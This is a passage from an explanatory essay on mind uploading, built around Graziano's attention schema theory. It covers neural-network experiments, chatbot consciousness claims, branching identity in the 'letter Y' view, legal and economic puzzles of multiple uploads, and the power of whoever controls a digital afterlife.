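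Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, did something similar with a small artificial neural network that played a video game. The network moved a paddle to catch a ball that fell through a ten-by-ten grid in ten steps, on a path the network could not fully predict. The ball was a black square, and at each step random noise turned about half of the other squares black as well. Only a movable three-by-three window, the network's attention, was free of noise. A second grid, which served as the attention schema, showed only the window's position.

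The network gained half a point at each step if the window contained the ball and lost half a point if it did not, so the maximum score was 5. After 150,000 training games, it scored about 3.5. When the researchers blanked the second grid, performance dropped sharply. Networks trained without this grid from the start reached only about 0.4. They could in principle have found the window by looking for the patch without noise, so the grid made information easier to use without adding any. Wilterson and Graziano acknowledge that a larger network, or one with more training, might have managed without the grid.

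The researchers had built the schema in this experiment themselves, but they would have to find it in an upload. Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) came closer to that situation in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*. They gave a network a second grid containing a square that it could move independently of its attention window. The network learned to use the square to keep track of the window. Given only the square, another network could identify the window's position among 64 possibilities 61 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent when the square moved at random. Randomizing the square's movements also reduced the average tracking score from 3.74 out of 4 to 0.93. The square gave only partial information about the window's position and did not copy its movements, so a schema that a brain had learned could be hard to recognize.

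Regular patterns of attention may be another sign of a schema. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained networks to distinguish real records of another network's attention from scrambled ones. The judging networks were right 53 percent of the time when neither they nor the observed networks had a schema, and 81 percent when both did. Most of the improvement came from giving the observed network a schema, which apparently made its attention more regular. Investigators might look for similar regularity in an upload.

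These networks could not talk, so the experiments tested only the prediction about controlling attention, not the one about claims of awareness. Wilterson and Graziano answer "yes and no" to the question of whether their network is conscious. It has a simple version of the information that may lead people to believe they are conscious, but it cannot think or talk about that information. If an upload passed the full test, investigators would know that its claim to be conscious had the same kind of cause as a person's. Tononi or Seth could accept that result and still doubt that the claim was true.

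### Chatbots and emotions

A chatbot's claim to be conscious is weaker evidence than an upload's, because chatbots learn from text by people who say they are conscious. The Cognitive Revolution's *More Truthful AIs Report Conscious Experience* describes research by Cameron Berg and colleagues at AE Studio, in which language models consistently claimed to have experiences when prompted to focus on their own processing. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, became more likely to claim consciousness when the researchers suppressed internal features associated with deception. This is some evidence that the models are not deliberately pretending. But a model that imitated sincere people would also claim to be conscious, because sincere people do.

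Graziano said in a 2026 interview with PRISM that language models have some of the pieces of consciousness, particularly the concepts, but lack people's stable, automatic self-models. Berg's results fit this view, since changing the prompt or a few internal features can alter what a model claims about itself. An upload, by contrast, would inherit the original person's automatic self-model. Investigators could also try the disabling test on a language model. If Graziano is right, they should not find a stable self-model whose removal disrupts both the control of attention and the claims of awareness.

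Graziano also thinks that current language models almost certainly have no genuine emotions, because they have no autonomic nervous system, the nerves that regulate the heart, sweating and digestion. He relies on William James's 1884 theory that an emotion is the brain's perception of the body's reaction, so people are sad because they cry.

By the same reasoning, an upload with no simulated body could be conscious yet have little or no emotion. Unless the simulation includes the body, this conflicts with Graziano's 2016 statement that a simulated brain would have the feelings of the original. His two positions are otherwise consistent, because a simulated brain has real attention for its schema to describe but no racing heart to perceive unless one is also simulated.

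An upload without a body would differ from a chatbot because it would have copies of the brain regions that monitor the heart and gut, though no signals would reach them. Some emotion might survive without those signals. Damasio has suggested that the brain can partly imitate a bodily reaction without involving the body. SelfAwarePatterns points out that most people with spinal cord injuries keep their mental faculties despite losing much of their bodily sensation. But their brains still receive hormones, and signals from the organs through the vagus nerve, which bypasses the spinal cord. An upload without a body would receive neither. It would still remember what grief was like, and it might say it was grieving even if, on James's theory, it was not.

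## Deciding who the upload is and how it would live among people

### The letter Y

If a scan leaves the original alive and the upload is conscious, two people remember the same childhood and the same drive to the clinic, and each believes they made the appointment. Graziano compares their relationship to the letter Y. The stem is the life up to the scan, one arm is the original's life afterwards, and the other is the upload's. Neither arm is the "real" one. Philosophers call this view branching.

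The upload would think the procedure had worked. In the 2013 Aeon essay, as quoted by the magazine Kill Screen, Graziano wrote that it would seem "like you entered a scanner and came out somewhere else". He was describing someone who had died and been replaced, so "you" meant the upload. If the original survives, that person leaves the clinic in the same body, still mortal.

Graziano compares the upload's arrival to waking from sleep. People lose consciousness every night and resume the same life in the morning because they still have their memories. An upload would have the same reason to think its life had continued. The comparison holds from the upload's point of view, but uploading, unlike sleep, can leave two people with the same memories.

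Graziano complains that *Tron* and *The Matrix* avoid the problem of the original and the copy both existing. In *Tron* a laser takes the hero apart and puts him inside a computer, so there is never more than one of him. In *The Matrix* people's bodies lie in tanks while they experience a simulation, and nobody copies their minds. In his 2015 interview with the Brain Preservation Foundation, Graziano said that writers invented the disappearing original "to solve a narrative problem" and called the idea total nonsense. This is a little harsh, because although copying a mind doesn't in itself remove the original, the only scanners that can resolve synapses today need a dead brain, so the first uploads may well have no living original.

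Even then, the upload could be copied. Graziano said in the same interview that there could eventually be "millions of you", some of them linked directly to other uploaded minds and able to read their thoughts. He called the breakdown of individuality the main philosophical challenge of our future. Copying only adds arms to the Y, but links would join them, possibly across different people's lives. Two linked uploads might both remember writing a letter that only one of them wrote. Attention schema theory suggests one way to count linked uploads, since a system with a single focus of attention and a single model of it would arguably be one subject, even if it came from several brains. But if two uploads shared memories and attended to different things, it isn't clear how many subjects there would be.

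### Whether the point of view comes along

Many people feel that the original has a better claim than the upload to being the same person. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, argued for this in Scientific American's *Why the “You” in an Afterlife Wouldn't Really Be You*. He distinguishes a person's memories from their point of view, the perspective from which they look out at the world. After a non-destructive scan, there would be two sets of memories and two points of view, but the original person would not see from both. Shermer knows of no mechanism that would move that person's point of view into the computer if they then died. He compares the upload to a twin, because twins don't regard each other as themselves.

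Hauskeller (2012) similarly points out in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* that two copies of a book can match in every word and still be two books. One could object that the story is the same in both, and that a mind is more like the story than the paper. Hauskeller replies that a story needs a reader. If two people read *Ulysses* at the same pace, thinking of nothing else, their minds might have identical contents for a while, but there would still be two readers.

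Neither argument shows that the original is the only true continuation. The twin comparison leaves out the stem of the Y, because twins have never shared an adult life, whereas the upload remembers the original's. Shermer concedes that a point of view survives sleep and anesthesia, and he mentions patients whom surgeons cool until the electrical activity in their neurons stops. Experience stops during the cooling while the brain persists, so his argument depends on the claim that a person has to keep the same brain, which is the point in dispute.

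The fullest defense of branching against Shermer comes from Keith Wiley, a board member of the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on uploading. In *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, Wiley (2023) objects to the prediction that "you" will stay in your body and watch the upload wake up elsewhere. He argues that this is circular because it assumes that the original is "you". He also argues that an unbroken view from the same pair of eyes doesn't prove that the original is you. Parents carry sleeping children to another room, and people in virtual reality headsets can feel that they have a different body, but nobody thinks that a new person has replaced them. Wiley compares the scan to a cell dividing, which leaves two cells with equal claims to descend from the first.

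His criticism of the prediction succeeds, but it shows only that the original's impression of having stayed put is no evidence against the upload, not that the upload is right. Graziano's 2013 sentence has the same fault in reverse, since it already uses "you" to mean the upload.

Chalmers illustrates the logical difficulty with Dave, whose brain is scanned to create an upload, DigiDave, while the original, BioDave, survives. If both were strictly identical to Dave, they would be identical to each other, but they are in different places and thinking different thoughts. So at most one of them can be Dave, and choosing between them requires a reason. On one theory, Dave is whichever later person is most closely related to him. That would be BioDave while he exists and DigiDave if the scan destroys the brain, so whether DigiDave is Dave would depend on what happens to someone else.

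The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a solution in 1984, using an imaginary operation in which surgeons move the two halves of a brain into two bodies. If only one half survived, most people would say the patient had survived, so it would be odd to call the operation fatal because the other half survived too. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity of memories, intentions and character, not identity, and that one person can be continuous in this way with two later people. Applied to uploading, this gives Graziano's Y a sound logical basis, since on this account Dave survives as both men although he is strictly identical to neither.

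Chalmers considers this the best reply open to an optimist, and his own instincts favor optimism, but he would hesitate before a destructive scan. He is more confident about gradual replacement, because it would be hard to name the step at which Dave died and there would be no second Dave to compete with. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about teletransportation, in which a machine destroys the body and builds an exact duplicate from new matter. Of those surveyed, 38 percent leaned toward the view that people would survive, and 31 percent thought they would die. When he and David Bourget repeated the survey in 2020, they asked about uploading directly. About 27 percent chose survival and 54 percent chose death.

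### Whether to pay for a scan

If Graziano is right about the Y, someone considering a non-destructive scan knows in advance how the upload and the original will each feel. The upload will be glad to have bought the scan. The original will have less money and the same life expectancy, and when that person is dying, the upload's existence will not make the death any less real to them. Both outcomes will certainly happen, so the scan is not a lottery with an even chance of waking up in the computer.

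Graziano's Y doesn't settle how much the buyer should care about the upload. A buyer who accepts Parfit's argument has nearly as much reason to pay for the upload's future as to save for old age. If the buyer agrees with Shermer, the money goes to a stranger with familiar memories, who may still matter to a spouse or be able to finish a project. No experiment could decide between the two views, because both sides predict that the upload will say it survived.

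However, a buyer who wrongly expects to survive as the upload loses only the price of a non-destructive scan, while a destructive scan also takes the buyer's remaining years. Anyone unsure whether Parfit is right therefore has good reason to put off a destructive scan until they have little time left to live.

### One person scanned three times

Graziano expects uploads to keep their jobs, votes and families. They would work remotely, call their children and follow the news. This is easy to picture when one person dies and one upload takes over, but much harder when the original is still alive and has been scanned more than once.

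Suppose a woman named Anna starts work at 25 and is married to Ben when a clinic first scans her at 40. She divorces Ben at 45, marries Carl at 48, and has a second scan at 50. At 55 she borrows $300,000, and she has repaid none of it by her third scan at 60. She retires at 65 with a pension based on 40 years of contributions. There are now four of them, Anna and the uploads Anna-40, Anna-50 and Anna-60. How many marriages, debts and pensions they have between them depends on the rule for deciding who each upload is.

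| | Only the original counts | Each keeps what she had at her scan | They share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1 | 4 | 4 quarter-votes |
| Marriages | 1, to Carl | 4 (1 to Ben, 3 to Carl) | no obvious way to share |
| Pensions | 1 | almost 3 | 1, in shares |
| Debt | $300,000 | $600,000 | $150,000 each for Anna and Anna-60 |

The simplest rule is to count only the original as the person, and Chalmers finds it natural to think that BioDave, the biological original, would keep Dave's possessions and friends. But this rule treats the uploads as mere copies, which Graziano denies they are, and it leaves them with nothing to live on.

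Letting each version keep what she had fits the Y best, but it also has the strangest results. Anna-40 still considers herself married to Ben and has never heard of the divorce. The lender can collect twice on one loan. The pension fund owes benefits for 15, 25, 35 and 40 years, or 115 in all, though it received only 40 years of contributions, and three of its four pensioners may never die. Worse, anyone could gain a thousand votes by paying for a thousand scans.

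Sharing one vote and one pension protects the other voters and the pension fund, but Anna could have another scan without asking her existing uploads, which would cut each share of the vote from a quarter to a fifth.

Graziano gives no rule for any of this, and the TED-Ed film leaves uploads' rights open. A contract signed before each scan would help with money, since the upload would remember agreeing to it. The contract couldn't bind Ben or Carl, who would have to consent for themselves. Voting would need a public rule. The least bad rule may be to give each original a single vote that passes to one chosen upload when the original dies, but that would leave some conscious adults without a vote.

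Recent American laws would avoid these puzzles by giving uploads no legal standing. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), at least nine states have passed or considered laws that deny AI legal personhood, consciousness or moral status, partly to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents. Tennessee's, enacted in April 2026, would almost certainly cover an upload, since the bill tracker FastDemocracy's summary says that a "person" does not include a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. Utah's would probably cover one too. Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) rules out personhood for "artificial intelligence" without defining it, so a lawyer could argue that an upload's intelligence is copied and not artificial, but the chapter also excludes inanimate objects and defines a human being as a member of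 *Homo sapiens*. A bill in Ohio, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions and produce outputs by computation, which describes an upload almost exactly. It would void Anna-50's marriage and assign anything she earned to whoever developed or ran her. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to act this year. The Regulatory Review found no expiry date in any of these laws, but a legislature could repeal them long before anyone uploads a person.

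### Copies at work

Anna's case involves only four people. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the long-term effects of AI, considers far larger numbers in Cold Takes' *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Intro)*. He considers digital immortality minor compared with productivity. A company could copy its best engineer as easily as any other software and run the copies faster than a living brain. It could also make temporary copies that work at high speed on one project and then retire to a slower life. Karnofsky expects unprecedented economic growth.

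Graziano's picture of uploads keeping their jobs assumes that those jobs would still exist. If copying a skilled worker cost little more than the computer time, pay for that kind of work would presumably fall toward that cost, for living people and uploads alike. When Graziano raised the prospect of millions of copies in 2015, he was concerned with its effect on individuality and didn't mention wages. Karnofsky's argument is more useful for judging how society would change, although it depends on copies being cheap to run. It also applies to any technology that duplicates humanlike minds, so ordinary AI may change the economy in this way before anyone is uploaded.

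### Who would hold power

Graziano gives two answers to who would be in charge. One is the uploads themselves. They would accumulate money, experience and connections for centuries, while each new generation of biological people started from nothing. Biological life would become a "larval stage" before people's real careers began. Compound interest makes the money part of this plausible. At 3 percent a year above inflation, $100,000 grows to about $1.9 million in a century and $37 million in two. Universities and churches already hold property for that long, but their leaders are replaced when they die, whereas an upload could keep the same friends, grudges and aims throughout.

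His other answer is whoever controls admission to a digital afterlife. In the closing passage of the Atlantic essay, which the blog post *Neuroscientist explores the ethical quandries of a digital afterlife* quotes, he predicts that it will probably be "a gated community". Somebody will have to choose among the rich, the politically connected, Nobel laureates and perhaps the members of one ethnic group. He imagines activists chanting that the afterlife is a right, as people now argue about health care. Early prices would keep most people out, since mapping one human brain would cost about $86 billion even at the prices projected for 2030.

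At first, whoever runs the computers would have more power than the uploads, because they could pause or switch off even a rich upload. Karnofsky describes an even stronger form of control, in which the operator of a virtual world programs it to reset itself and the people in it to an earlier state whenever the wrong party takes power. Uploads would gain the kind of power Graziano describes only if they owned their machines or the law protected them, and the laws in Tennessee and Utah make such protection less likely.

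Whoever controlled admission could also use it to control the living. Graziano observes that religion can be coercive even though nobody can confirm the afterlife it promises, and asks how much more coercive a demagogue would be with one that people could verify. Someone who gives a preacher's heaven a one in ten chance of being real has reason to discount it heavily, but most of that doubt would disappear if their dead mother called every Sunday to say she was happy there. A regime could also make threats credible by keeping a dissident alive indefinitely in a hell it had built and letting his family hear from him.

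The call would show the family that something with their mother's voice and memories was running, but not that it was conscious or free to complain, and the regime could script the conversation. Because the family would take the call as stronger proof than it was, a fake heaven would coerce them almost as well as a real one.

Branching weakens one of Graziano's examples, the suicide bomber who earns a place in the digital afterlife. The regime would have to scan him before the attack, so the upload would wake up with no memory of the bombing. The man carrying the bomb would be the other branch, and he would die. If he understood this, he might well change his mind on the way there. A demagogue would do better to promise a scan at the end of a long life of obedience.

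### The benefits he expects

Graziano remains optimistic, partly because uploading would preserve the skill and judgment that people spend decades acquiring and now mostly lose when they die. Books preserve facts and arguments, but an uploaded surgeon or diplomat could also answer new questions. Uploads would be useful as advisers, but the benefit is more doubtful if they also keep their posts. Young people often make progress by replacing older ones, and a department whose founders never retired might preserve their mistakes along with their wisdom.

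The other benefit is space travel. A living crew needs air, food and protection from radiation, and would die of old age on the way to all but the nearest stars. An upload needs electricity and a working computer, and its crewmates could pause it for a thousand years and restart it on arrival. Karnofsky makes the same argument on a larger scale, saying digital people could live wherever computers can run. This benefit depends less than Graziano's other hopes on settling who the upload is, because the original could stay home while the upload travels, and the two would lead different lives.
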